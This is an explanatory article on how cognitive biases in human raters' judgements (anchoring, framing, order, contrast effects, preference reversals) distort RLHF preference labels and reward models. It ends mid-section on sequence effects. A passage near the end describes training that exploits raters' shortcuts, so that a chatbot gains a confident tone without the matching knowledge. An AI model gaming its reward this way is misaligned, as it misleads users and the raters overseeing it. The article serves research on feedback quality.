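# Cognitive biases in the human judgements used to train AI systems

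## How human judgements become a training signal

Companies that build AI chatbots train them partly on human judgements. People called raters compare or score answers that a model has written, or label text, and engineers use the results to change how the model answers. Raters get little time for each item and often know little about its subject. Psychologists have found that people in this position tend to err in a particular direction, because the order, wording and layout of what they see affect their judgements. This tendency is called a cognitive bias. A biased judgement affects one decision in most settings, but in training data it can affect every answer the model later gives.

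Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) made human judgements a standard ingredient in training AI systems. It trains a model to produce outputs that score highly on a reward learned from those judgements. OpenAI established the usual recipe in 2022 with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The recipe starts from a base model, which can only continue a text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 continuing the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model supplies George W. Bush's name, then goes on to mention the governor of Florida, a deadline in a law on internet gambling and the weekday on which 2009 began. Engineers first train such a model on some 10,000 examples of questions with good answers, until it replies instead of rambling, and then raters judge its outputs.

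### From one comparison to a reward

Suppose a model writes two answers to the prompt "How can I improve my sleep quality?" One is a single sentence about regular hours, caffeine and a dark bedroom. The other has a title, a numbered list for tonight, bullet points for every day and a rule to remember. A rater reads both and picks the long one. The record of that choice is a preference label. Raters may also grade how much better one answer is. An early Anthropic interface offered eight grades, from "A is far better" to "B is far better", with no option for a tie. But Lambert notes that the engineers still reduced the grade to a choice between A and B before training on it. When several raters have judged the same pair, developers pool their choices, for instance by majority, as Coyne (2026) describes in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*.

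The labels then train a reward model. This is usually a language model with a changed last layer, so that it puts out one number for a prompt and an answer instead of more text. To get from choices to numbers, engineers use a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If answers A and B have rewards r(A) and r(B), the chance that a judge chooses A is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

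If the long answer has a reward of 3 and the short one a reward of 2, the gap is 1, and the formula gives a probability of 1/(1 + 0.37), or 73%, that the judge picks the long answer. Equal rewards give 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Only the gap matters, so rewards of 103 and 102 would also give 73%. Researchers who study fallible judges often multiply the gap by a rationality coefficient, β, which represents how reliably the judge picks the option with the higher reward. The standard formula in effect sets β to 1, while at β = 0 the judge picks at random.

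Training runs the formula backwards, from choices to rewards. For each label, the reward model's penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the rater's choice. The penalty is 0.69 for a gap of 0, 0.31 for a gap of 1 in favour of the rater's choice, and 1.31 for a gap of 1 against it. Training adjusts the model to reduce these penalties until its gaps fit the choices as well as they can. If 73 raters in 100 take the long answer, the best-fitting gap is very close to 1. The formula has no term for why raters chose an answer, so the gap is the same whether those 73 people liked the advice or the bullet points.

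In the last step, the chatbot writes new answers, the reward model scores them in place of human raters, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. A penalty limits how far the chatbot drifts from the starting model. Engineers choose the optimisation strength (η), which is how hard training pushes the model towards high reward and away from its starting behaviour. For InstructGPT, OpenAI trained the reward model on comparisons for about 33,000 prompts and then ran reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimisation, skip the separate reward model and train the chatbot directly on the same kind of preference labels.

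The procedure depends on three assumptions, which Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) set out in *Position*: each rater has a preference about the answers, the task captures it, and pooling the raters' judgements recovers the true signal when they disagree. All three can be roughly right. If one answer is on topic and the other is garbled, raters have a preference, their clicks record it, and any disagreement comes mostly from slips. The assumptions become less reliable as the question gets harder or vaguer. A rater who has to score a routine greeting may have no preference but must still enter a score. When raters are asked which answer is more "helpful", one may look for information, another for emotional support and a third for something to do next, and an average of their judgements measures none of these.

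In 1947 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences fit on a single numerical scale if they meet a few conditions. One is transitivity, which means that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. RLHF relies on that result to justify using a single reward number. In Lambert's view, given in *Lecture 8* of his course, raters meet essentially none of the conditions, because their preferences drift, depend on context and have many dimensions. This goes too far as a claim about every rating task, since plenty of comparisons are easy, but it looks about right for contested or technical questions.

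### A judge with limited time

The usual account of why raters fall short comes from Herbert Simon. In the 1950s he criticised the assumption, then common in economics, that decision-makers have complete information about their options, foresee the consequences perfectly, and can work out which option is best, however long the calculation. He wanted a theory of behaviour that fits the information and computing power living creatures have, and he called this bounded rationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* retells his example of chess. A player who tried to find the best move by exhaustive calculation would have to evaluate more positions than there are molecules in the universe, so people must choose their moves some other way.

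Simon proposed that people satisfice. They set an aspiration level, which is the least they will accept, and go through the options until one reaches it. This need not be a failing. The statistician Leonard Savage pointed out that the strict theory of rational choice would require a person forced to bet on a remote digit of π to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize.

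A rater with no legal training might have to compare two 800-word answers on whether a tenant may withhold rent over a broken boiler. Reading both once takes six or seven minutes at an ordinary pace. Judging them properly means finding the statute and checking each claim against it, which could easily take an hour. Lambert puts the cost of one piece of human preference data at around a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars, which is seldom enough to pay for that hour. So the rater relies on quicker signs of quality, such as whether an answer addresses the question, sounds confident, is well laid out, or conflicts with anything the rater happens to know. When one answer seems good enough and the other a little worse, the rater picks the first and moves on.

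Judging an answer by its confidence and layout is reasonable for the rater, since it saves an hour and these signs often do accompany quality. It is worse for the developer, because the reward model may go on to score every later answer by the same signs, including answers whose confidence and layout don't reflect their accuracy.

The standard defence of collecting comparisons is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. Lambert calls this one of the core intuitions behind the practice. It holds well for two poems about a goldfish but mostly fails for the broken boiler, because spotting the wrong answer takes much of the knowledge needed to write the right one.

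### Random error and bias

The effect of these shortcuts on the data depends on whether the errors they cause cancel out. Random error scatters judgements around the right value, so it averages out over many raters, but bias shifts judgements in one direction and remains however many raters there are.

The Bradley–Terry formula shows how random error differs from a shared bias. If the true reward for the short answer about sleep is 1 higher than for the long one, careful raters choose the short answer 73% of the time. If 30% of raters instead choose at random without reading, its share falls to 66% and the fitted gap shrinks to 0.67. More labels would not restore the full gap, but they would make it more certain that the short answer is ahead. If every rater instead reads carefully but favors length, as if the longer answer had a reward bonus of 1.5, the long answer leads by 0.5 and wins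 62% of comparisons. More raters with the same preference would only make this wrong ranking look more certain.

In real data, nobody knows the true difference in quality between two outputs, so the cause of a 62–38 split among raters is hard to identify. The difference could be small and correctly perceived, or large but obscured by careless clicking. A bias could also have led most raters to prefer the worse output, or the raters could be two groups who want different things. Calling any of these judgements errors requires a standard for what counts as correct.

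### Three standards for a distorted judgement

The easiest standard to apply is consistency, under which a judgement is distorted if it contradicts the rater's other judgements. This requires no answer key, because a researcher can show the same pair twice, in a different order or with the question reworded, and count the reversals. Philosophers have long used this test. *Inquiry under bounds* describes a "Standard Picture", dominant by the middle of the twentieth century, on which rationality is entirely a matter of being consistent or coherent.

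A consistency test can fault people who have done nothing wrong. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, people change their minds, so a preference on Monday that conflicts with one on Friday is no evidence of holding contradictory preferences at a single moment. Full consistency may also be an unfair demand, because nobody can check all their beliefs against one another. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* reports that some philosophers have doubted for this reason whether complete consistency is the right norm. The test can also miss errors, since anyone who makes the same mistake every time will pass it.

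A second standard is factual accuracy. If a rater chose an answer that gets the law wrong over one that gets it right, the label is bad, even if the rater would make the same choice every time. Applying this standard requires an answer key, and there is none for deciding which of two replies to a nervous speaker is kinder. Even where facts exist, they do not settle every label, because both answers may be wrong and the rater may correctly pick the one that is less wrong.

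Under the remaining standard, reflection, a judgement is distorted if the rater would reject it after thinking it over, with more time, better information or knowledge of what had swayed the choice. This standard applies to matters of taste. It also fits an old complaint among economists, which Lambert traces through Amartya Sen and Albert Hirschman, that a choice is not the same as a preference and that people have preferences about their own preferences. A smoker may reach for a cigarette while wishing not to want it, and a rater may similarly be swayed by confident prose but prefer not to be. The standard is hard to apply in practice because raters seldom get a second look, and whoever supplies the extra information can steer the result.

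The same label can be right by one of these standards and wrong by another. Suppose a user with a cold asks whether antibiotics would help. Answer A warmly recommends a short course. Answer B is curt but correct: colds come from viruses, and antibiotics do not act on viruses. The rater, who grew up taking antibiotics for every cold, picks B when it is at the top of the screen, then picks A an hour later when A is at the top. By consistency, the two labels conflict, and there is no way to tell which to keep. By fact, the first is right and the second is wrong. If the rater then learns about the switch and is asked which choice should stand, the rater's faith in antibiotics leads them to keep A and reject the correct label. A page from a medical textbook might change the rater's mind again, so the result of reflection depends on how much the rater learns before reflecting.

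The right standard depends on what the developer wants raters for. Coyne separates three jobs that papers on RLHF tend to conflate. The first is to extend the designers' own views to cases they have no time to judge, so a label the designers disagree with is a mistake they may overrule. The second is to give evidence about a fact, so expertise matters and a majority vote can cancel out individual errors. The third is to exercise some authority, as a representative sample of the public, over how the system should behave. In this third role, two raters can disagree without either being wrong, and high agreement between raters, a common measure of data quality, does not show that the labels are good.

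### Where people still judge in 2026

Human comparisons are no longer the only practical source of feedback for this kind of training. For mathematics and programming, developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer against a known solution or runs the code against tests. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 largely in this way, but the final stage mixed checkable problems with reward models for general preferences. An automatic check removes the rater's biases from the judgement of correctness, but developers must still decide what else to reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists style, consistency and answer length among the other qualities they might want to reward.

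For open-ended tasks, developers often replace the human rater with a language model, called an AI judge. Much of the appeal is the price, which Lambert puts at under a cent per judgement from a leading model. Many developers give the judge a rubric, a list of criteria for each prompt. In one of Lambert's examples, the prompt asks for five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition. The rubric requires exactly five artefacts, which a simple count can check, but it also requires language that "stimulates curiosity", and that takes judgement. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* warns that training on rubrics depends strongly on the quality of the judge. AI judges have their own faults, including inconsistency and a bias towards their own output. People therefore still write the benchmarks and reference labels that developers use to test AI judges, and some developers send the hardest comparisons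 to human raters and the rest to AI judges.

Developers also still collect feedback directly from people. Anthropic states in its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, the document that accompanies the model's release, that it engages workers through data platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing, which means trying to provoke bad behaviour. Ordinary users contribute too. ChatGPT has at times shown people two answers and asked them to choose one, many products have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and makers of image generators train on which picture a user picks. Some of these votes are used in training, and others only to compare models. Arena, a site where visitors vote between anonymous models, reached annualised revenue of about $100 million within roughly eight months of launching a paid testing service, according to Lambert.

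The share of preference data that comes from people is not public for the newest models. Lambert reports that companies regard their human data as a major competitive advantage, and that no open model has been released with both its full human preference data and an account of how the developers collected it. He explains why companies keep paying for human data with a rule of thumb that it is "high-noise and low-bias", while AI feedback is low-noise and high-bias. This is a practitioner's summary with no measurements to support it, and "low-bias" means less biased than an AI judge. In the same book, he warns buyers of human data about labels that favour long answers, familiar formatting and agreement with the user.

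## What laboratory psychology found about ratings and choices

Since the late 1960s, psychologists have shown that people's ratings and choices shift with details that should make no difference. Most psychologists who study judgement would therefore hesitate to call human ratings "low-bias", which is Lambert's term. Experimenters usually write two versions of a question that ought to get the same answer, give each version to a random half of the participants and compare the two groups' answers. If the groups are large enough, a clear difference between their answers must come from the version.

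### Anchoring

*Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), by the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman, describes the best-known of these experiments. Participants watched a wheel of fortune stop on a number between 0 and 100. They then said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was higher or lower than that number, and estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in a group that started from 10 and 45 in a group that started from 65. Everyone could see that the number was arbitrary, and paying people for accuracy did not weaken its effect. Tversky and Kahneman named the effect anchoring and argued that people start from a value in front of them and stop adjusting too soon.

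An anchor can also come from the judge's own unfinished work. In another experiment, high-school students had five seconds to estimate a product on a blackboard. Those who saw 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8 gave a median estimate of 512, while those who saw the same numbers in descending order gave 2,250. The right answer is 40,320. Presumably the students multiplied the first few numbers and extrapolated. A rater could make the same mistake by settling on a provisional score after the first paragraph of a long answer and adjusting it while skimming the rest.

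Rating screens can also supply anchors, such as a model's suggested score, an earlier rater's score or a slider that starts at 7. These numbers should distort scores more than they distort choices between two answers, because a choice involves no number. A suggested choice could still bias the rater towards it.

Measures of confidence are just as sensitive to format. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group about 24 quantities, such as the air distance from New Delhi to Peking. For each, people named a value for which they would give odds of 9 to 1 that the truth lay on a particular side. A second group saw the first group's typical values and stated the odds themselves. If format made no difference, their odds should also have been about 9 to 1, but the median was 3 to 1. When developers ask raters how sure they are, the answers will probably depend on the format of the question.

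### Framing

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes against it. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people, and that the second had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and otherwise would save nobody. Of these students, 72% chose the first programme. Another group read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die. Under the second, there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and otherwise all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the first programme. University teachers and physicians showed the same reversal.

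The two psychologists explained this with prospect theory, which holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each further life or dollar matters less than the one before. Saving 200 people for sure therefore seems better than a one-in-three chance of saving 600, and losing 400 for sure seems worse than a two-in-three chance of losing 600.

Changing one word in a question can change how people answer it. *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, by Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, describes a 1941 survey in which Donald Rugg asked Americans whether the United States should allow speeches against democracy, and 62% said no. When he asked whether it should forbid them, only 46% said yes. A developer who asks raters which answers a chatbot should be allowed to give may therefore end up with a stricter policy than one who asks the same people which answers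 to forbid.

Framing can occur in the instructions given to raters or in the answers they judge, and the effect on training differs. Slanted instructions can shift the whole set of labels, but a reward model usually receives only the prompt and the answer, so it can't learn what caused the shift. When one answer says a treatment works for 90% of patients and another says it fails for 10%, the framing is in the text the reward model receives, and the model can learn to score one wording higher.

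### Contrast and assimilation

A judgement also depends on what the judge has just seen. In a contrast effect, a mediocre item seems better after several bad ones. In assimilation, the judgement moves towards the earlier items instead.

In 1965 the American psychologist Allen Parducci proposed a simple formula for contrast. He suggested that people rate an item by compromising between its position in the range they have seen and its rank among the items. Suppose a rater gives both equal weight and sees five answers whose true quality is 1, 2, 3, 5 and 9. The answer of quality 5 is halfway along the range and better than three of the other four, so its score is the average of 0.5 and 0.75, or 6.3 on a ten-point scale. Among answers of quality 1, 5, 7, 8 and 9, it is still halfway along the range but better than only one of the other four, so its score falls to 3.8.

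Assimilation is common when people want to appear consistent. In 1950, Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley asked Americans whether communist reporters should be free to work in the United States. Support was higher among people who had just been asked whether communist countries should admit American reporters. Similarly, a rater who has excused a made-up quotation in one answer may feel bound to excuse another in the next.

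Psychologists have no reliable rule for predicting which of the two effects will be stronger in a new task. Developers can limit the damage by shuffling the order separately for each rater, which turns most of the bias into random error.

### Preference reversals

People can contradict themselves about the same two options when they are asked to respond in a different way. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, built pairs of bets with nearly equal average winnings. In one pair, the safe bet had a 99% chance to win $4 and a 1% chance to lose $1, and the risky bet had a 33% chance to win $16 and a 67% chance to lose $2. In the first experiment, 173 students chose between the bets in each pair, worked on something else for about an hour, and then named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet.

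Of these students, 127 (73%) put a higher price on the risky bet every time they had chosen the safe one. The opposite contradiction was rare, and 83% never showed it. Carelessness would have produced the two contradictions in more equal numbers, and the students had described most of their choices as more than slight preferences. Lichtenstein and Slovic concluded that people use different procedures for the two tasks. To set a price, they start with the prize, which is already in dollars, and adjust it downwards too little. When they choose, they have no such starting point, so the odds count for more.

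Another 66 students, who named the highest price they would pay for a bet instead of a selling price, reversed less often. Reversals still occurred with real stakes. In a third experiment, 14 students played the bets on a roulette wheel and kept their winnings. Six made the predicted reversal every time they could, and five made it sometimes. According to a Lichtenstein and Slovic interview transcript, one student chose the safer bet all three times and valued it at 400 points each time, but valued the riskier one at 500, 650 and 550.

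The experimenters pressed 11 of the students to change their minds. Six did so after a little persuasion. Three gave in only after hearing how a trader could take their points by selling them the risky bet, swapping it for the safe one and buying that back at its lower price. The other two refused, saying their answers reflected what they felt. Lichtenstein and Slovic later repeated the work in Las Vegas (*Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*) and found reversals for losing bets as well as winning ones.

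Raters also judge answers in two formats, scores and choices, and developers often convert the scores into preference labels. The gambling results suggest that the two formats are not interchangeable. Raters who score accuracy out of ten may focus on things that are easy to count, such as mistakes, but when they choose directly between answers, they may give more weight to which one seems safer to rely on.

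### Choices that run in a circle

A single reward number for each answer cannot represent the preferences of someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, tried to produce such cycles. He made five gambles in which the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00 in steps of 25 cents, while the chance of winning rose from 7 in 24 to 11 in 24. He showed each chance as the size of a black sector on a disc, which made small differences hard to see. Tversky expected people to choose the larger prize when comparing neighbouring gambles, but the better chance when comparing the two at opposite ends of the series.

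Tversky screened 18 Harvard students for circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. He picked the eight who tended towards them and tested them once a week for five weeks. Six of the eight showed circular preferences, and for five of them the pattern was too strong to attribute to chance. One student chose each gamble over the next in the series 75% to 85% of the time, but chose the first over the last only 15% of the time. When Tversky explained transitivity, the principle that preferences should not be circular, the students were almost certain that their own preferences obeyed it.

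*Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) offers a different explanation, in which circular totals can arise from rankings that are consistent on any given day. In its example, a student offers his professor a choice between two meeting places each time they meet. She teaches in three different buildings and always picks the place nearest to where she is teaching, so her ranking changes with the building. Over many weeks, her choices add up to a circle. She picks the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two times in three.

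If someone's preferences vary but are transitive at every moment, the choice rates must satisfy

$$P(A \text{ over } B) + P(B \text{ over } C) - P(A \text{ over } C) \le 1$$

The professor's rates give 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3, which is exactly 1. Regenwetter and colleagues tested this condition on Tversky's data and on more than 20 other studies, and found violations about as often as chance would produce. Birnbaum (2010) found that very few people choose by the kind of rule Tversky had in mind. So the evidence that individuals hold circular preferences is weak.

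The distinction makes little difference to a reward model. Each of the professor's three places is chosen in two thirds of its comparisons with one of the others and in one third of its comparisons with the remaining one, so the Bradley–Terry model fits equal rewards to all three and predicts an even split for every pair. The model does not capture her strong and sensible preference because the labels do not record which building she was in.

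### Decoys and separate evaluation

The set of options can also change which one people choose. Suppose a rater is torn between a thorough but slow-moving answer and a brief, lively one. A developer adds a third answer, as slow as the thorough one but less complete. Nobody should want the third answer, but adding it makes the thorough one more popular. Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, discovered this decoy effect in choices between products. It violates regularity, the rule that adding an option can never make people more likely to choose an existing one. According to Rath et al., in *Asymmetric Dominance of Perceptual Decoy*, the theorist Duncan Luce observed in 1977 that regularity was the only axiom of rational choice that no data had yet violated.

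The attraction effect varies in size. Mishra, Umesh and Stem (1993) studied it with beer, cars and television sets in *Antecedents of the Attraction Effect*. They traced much of the variation to seven factors, including people's knowledge of the product, their involvement in the task and how similar the decoy looked to the option it helped. A rater who sees only two answers at a time sees no decoy, but the raters for InstructGPT ranked between four and nine answers at once, so one answer could act as a decoy for another.

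People can also value an option differently when they see it alone than when they see it beside another. In a 1996 experiment, Christopher Hsee asked students what they would pay for a second-hand music dictionary. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, while the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw only one dictionary offered about $24 for the intact one and $20 for the torn one. Students who saw both offered about $19 for the intact one and $27 for the torn one. Hsee argued that few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot until they see another number, whereas a torn cover looks bad even without a comparison.

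Completeness in an AI answer is probably like the number of entries, and a spelling mistake like the torn cover. If so, raters will reward polish when they score answers one at a time and give more weight to coverage when they compare them.

People can still choose badly when they compare options two at a time. Tversky and Kahneman gave 150 students two decisions together, one about gains and one about losses, and 73% picked a combination that was worse than another available to them. They showed 86 other students the two combinations with the outcomes already added up, and all of them chose the better one. The first group had all the information but treated the decisions separately.

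### Preferences made on the spot

By the 1990s many psychologists had stopped treating these effects as distortions of an existing preference. Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often construct a preference when asked for it, using whatever considerations are prominent at the time. On this view, the students who priced one bet higher and chose the other had no settled ranking that either method could reveal. Ghafouri and colleagues connect this view with the political scientist John Zaller's account of opinion surveys, in which people hold a mixture of considerations and answer from the few that come to mind.

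Philip Converse reported in 1964 that when the same Americans were asked the same political questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960, their earlier answers on some issues barely predicted their later ones. He concluded that many had no opinion on these issues and had answered more or less at random. Such answers are called non-attitudes. His critics objected that vague questions would produce the same instability in people who did have opinions, and Christopher Achen argued in 1975 that faulty questions explained most of it. The dispute matters for rating because developers can reduce instability by clarifying vague questions, but this won't help if raters have no opinion.

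Constructed preferences and non-attitudes call for different treatment. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that if a rater picks the gentler of two replies in 75% of settings, training on this as a weak preference can be defensible. A label based on a non-attitude contains no information about what the rater prefers, and a label that follows surface wording or screen position teaches the model the wrong thing. A developer can't tell these cases apart from a single label and has to ask the rater again later, in different words or in a different order.

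People's explanations of their choices are less informative than they seem. In a study by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. When explaining their choices, none of them mentioned position, and they cited differences that did not exist.

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed participants pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive one. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons, but on some trials used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead. Participants noticed only 13% of these swaps at the time, as Wu (2026) recounts in *Aligning to Illusions*, and many gave detailed reasons for a choice they had not made. This effect is called choice blindness.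 When experimenters reversed participants' stated moral or political attitudes, participants noticed more often, in a third to a half of trials. Wu has since tried the same kind of swap on people who judge AI answers.

Choice blindness means that a fluent justification is poor evidence that a label records what the rater chose, and even weaker evidence of why they chose it. It does not prove that people had no real preference when they first chose, since they may have had one and forgotten which face they preferred.

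### What held up in large replications

Since about 2011, many famous psychology findings have failed to replicate in other laboratories. The effects in this literature have mostly replicated more reliably. Klein and colleagues retested 13 effects in 2014 with 6,344 participants in 36 samples. The effect sizes below are in standard deviations, where 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

| Effect | Original size | Replicated size |
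|---|---|---|
| Anchoring, four questions | 0.93 | 1.17 to 2.42 |
| Framing as gains or losses | 1.13 | 0.60 |
| Range of answer options | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Question order, foreign reporters | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| US flag in a photograph | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| Banknotes in the background | 0.80 | −0.02 |

The framing effect shrank by almost half but remained sizeable. The "range of answer options" effect comes from a study of television viewing. More people reported watching for over two and a half hours a day when the scale ran up to "more than four and a half hours" than when it stopped at "more than two and a half hours". Respondents apparently took the middle of the scale as normal, and raters may do the same with a scale for harm or quality. The allow-or-forbid wording also had a very large effect, of 1.96. The two failed replications both involved background images meant to shift political views.

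The anchoring figures are less dramatic than they look. The original effect size came from a different design, and participants in the replication learned something true, such as that a city had more than a certain number of inhabitants. A sensible person would use that information, whereas the wheel of fortune gave participants none to use.

Results differed little between people who took part online and those in a laboratory, which matters because much rating work is also done online. One of the online samples consisted of 1,000 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks.

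A larger project, *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018), reran 28 findings with 15,305 participants and confirmed only 15 of them. One was Hsee's result on separate evaluation, tested in a version where people judged a $45 scarf a more generous gift than a $55 coat. Numbers that people merely happened to see, such as one in a product's name, had almost no anchoring effect. The project also did not reproduce a 1991 result on how a question about one's relationship affects answers to a later question about one's life, which is another reason not to assume that order effects run in a particular direction.

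In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to show that preference reversals came from poor incentives or confusion, but their experiments produced the reversals anyway. The decoy effect is less robust. Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin reported in 2014 that it appears mainly when numbers describe the options, and mostly disappears when people see pictures or try the products. Prose answers aren't presented as a table of numbers, so decoys probably have little effect on raters.

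### The case for the shortcuts

Even researchers who accept all these results disagree about whether they show poor thinking. Tversky and Kahneman called the shortcuts behind the errors "highly economical and usually effective". Gerd Gigerenzer, a German psychologist, has argued for decades that these strengths deserve far more emphasis. He holds that whether a shortcut is good or bad depends on how well it suits the environment where people use it.

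Gigerenzer's favourite examples are cases where knowing or using less information gives better answers. Daniel Goldstein and Gigerenzer asked students whether San Diego or San Antonio had more inhabitants. About two thirds of the American students correctly chose San Diego, and so did all the German students, many of whom had never heard of San Antonio. Large cities are in the news more, so recognising a name is good evidence of size. In other work, Gigerenzer's group tested a rule that decides between two options using only the best clue that separates them. On new data, the rule predicted slightly better than multiple regression, a standard statistical method that weighs every clue, because regression also fitted chance patterns in the data used to fit it.

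Some framing effects look reasonable on this view. Craig McKenzie and Jonathan Nelson showed in 2003 that people tend to call a glass "half empty" if it used to be full, and "half full" if it used to be empty. A speaker's choice of words therefore carries information, and a listener has reason to react to it. David Mandel argued in 2014 that many people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", in which case the two versions of the disease problem are not equivalent. A rater who prefers "works for 90% of patients" might likewise be responding to a real recommendation, at least when a knowledgeable person wrote it.

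Falk Lieder and Tom Griffiths make a more mathematical argument, called resource-rational analysis. They ask how a mind should work if thinking takes time and effort, and show that the best available policy produces some biases. Anchoring is their clearest case. Suppose a person starts from an anchor that is 40 points too high, and each step of thought removes a fifth of the remaining error. The first step removes 8 points and the next removes 6.4. If a step is worth the effort only when it removes at least 4 points, the person should stop after four steps, still about 16 points too high. If removing 1 point is enough, the person should take ten steps and end up about 4 points too high. The remaining error is a bias towards the anchor, but reducing it further would take more effort than the extra accuracy is worth.

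This account predicts that anchoring should grow when people lose more by taking time and shrink when they lose more by making errors. Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues reported that pattern in 2018. The account fits badly with the wheel-of-fortune experiment, where paying participants for accuracy did not reduce anchoring, unless more thought would not have improved their estimates. If the account is right, raters paid per item should anchor more than raters paid by the hour, and developers could reduce the bias by changing how they pay raters.

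These replies are persuasive about the person doing the judging, but less reassuring about the use of the judgements in training. At the end of their 1971 paper, Lichtenstein and Slovic wrote that rough methods may save effort and lose little, but that someone who relies on them assumes the world is not set up to exploit them. Their experiments were set up to do that, and chatbot training does it without anyone intending it, because it tries many kinds of answer and keeps those that score well. Training can then produce a confident tone without the knowledge that usually goes with it, so the shortcut of judging an answer by its confidence no longer works well.

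### From gambles to long answers

The laboratory results suggest hypotheses about raters, but they are a poor guide to the size of raters' biases. A bet in these experiments has a prize, a loss and two probabilities, while two AI answers can differ in dozens of ways at once, several of which may push the rater in opposite directions. Participants also usually answer an unusual question only once, whereas raters may see hundreds of similar items, with written guidelines and checks on their work. Practice could weaken a bias or turn it into a habit.

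Many of the classic experiments also rest on a single story or a handful of items. Monin and Oppenheimer point out in *The Limits of Direct Replications and the Virtues of Stimulus Sampling* that repeating one scenario in dozens of laboratories shows that the scenario works, not that the effect extends to others. For example, the success of the disease problem is little evidence of how much framing matters in a paragraph on mortgages. Lindner and El-Assady (2022) call for more realistic models of the people who give feedback to AI systems in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, but find that cognitive psychology is often too broad to guide their design.

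Experimenters also design their materials to bring the effect out, usually by making the options nearly equal. The bets that produced reversals had almost identical average winnings. When Tversky widened the gaps between the chances of winning in his gambles, the number of students whose choices formed the expected circle fell from 13 of 36 to 6. The Bradley–Terry formula implies that a bias likewise shifts raters' choices more when two answers are close in quality. If the answers are equal, a bias worth 0.5 in reward raises the favoured answer's chance of being chosen from 50% to 62%. If the better answer leads by 3, the same bias against it lowers its chance only from 95% to 92%.

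## Experiments on people who label text: order and anchoring

Researchers can test whether the effects seen in the laboratory also affect training data by giving the same texts to comparable raters under different conditions and comparing the labels. Most experiments on order and anchoring have used classification, in which a rater decides whether a text belongs in a category such as hate speech. Choosing between two AI answers is a different task, so the results apply to it only partly.

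### Position in the batch

In late 2022, survey researchers and computer scientists recruited Americans through Prolific, a site for paid online studies, to label 3,000 tweets. Each person received a batch of 50 and decided whether each tweet contained hate speech and whether it contained offensive language. Fifteen people labelled each batch. In *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024) used 44,550 of these judgements, from 908 raters, to test whether a tweet's place in the batch affected how people labelled it.

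The researchers had sorted the tweets into batches and ordered them at random, so the fiftieth tweet should on average have been as hateful or offensive as the first. Yet raters were 2.8 percentage points less likely to call the fiftieth tweet hateful than the first, and 4.5 points less likely to call it offensive. Overall, they called about 30% of tweets hateful and 56% offensive, so each drop was a little under a tenth of the overall rate.

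Several things could cause this decline. Raters may tire and stop looking for offence. They may get used to it, so that a rude tweet seems mild after forty worse ones (a contrast effect). Or they may have been too strict at first and learned to apply the definitions properly, in which case the later labels are better.

The data cannot separate these explanations, because all 15 raters of a batch saw the tweets in the same order, so the fortieth tweet always followed the same 39 others. To isolate contrast, an experimenter would have to keep that tweet in fortieth place but show some raters mild tweets before it and others vile ones. To isolate fatigue, the experimenter would have to keep the same tweets around it but show them all early to some raters and late to others.

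Beck and colleagues lean towards attributing the decline to fatigue or boredom, but their results fit that explanation only loosely. Raters applied two labels, hate speech and offensive language, using five versions of the labelling screen, and the decline was statistically significant in only five of the ten combinations of label and version. In one version, raters checked 50 tweets for hate speech and then the same 50 for offensive language. That should be tiring, but the decline was not significant in either round.

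### The item just before

A narrower question is whether a judgement depends on the one immediately before it. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, looked for this in existing data from paid online workers. They fitted an equation of the form

$$\text{score}_t = a + b \cdot \text{score}_{t-1} + c \cdot \text{expert}_t + \text{error}$$

where score_t is a worker's score for an item, score_{t−1} is the same worker's score for the previous item, and expert_t is an expert's score for the current item. If workers judged each item on its merits, b would be zero. A positive b means that scores are pulled towards the previous one (assimilation), and a negative b means that they are pushed away from it.

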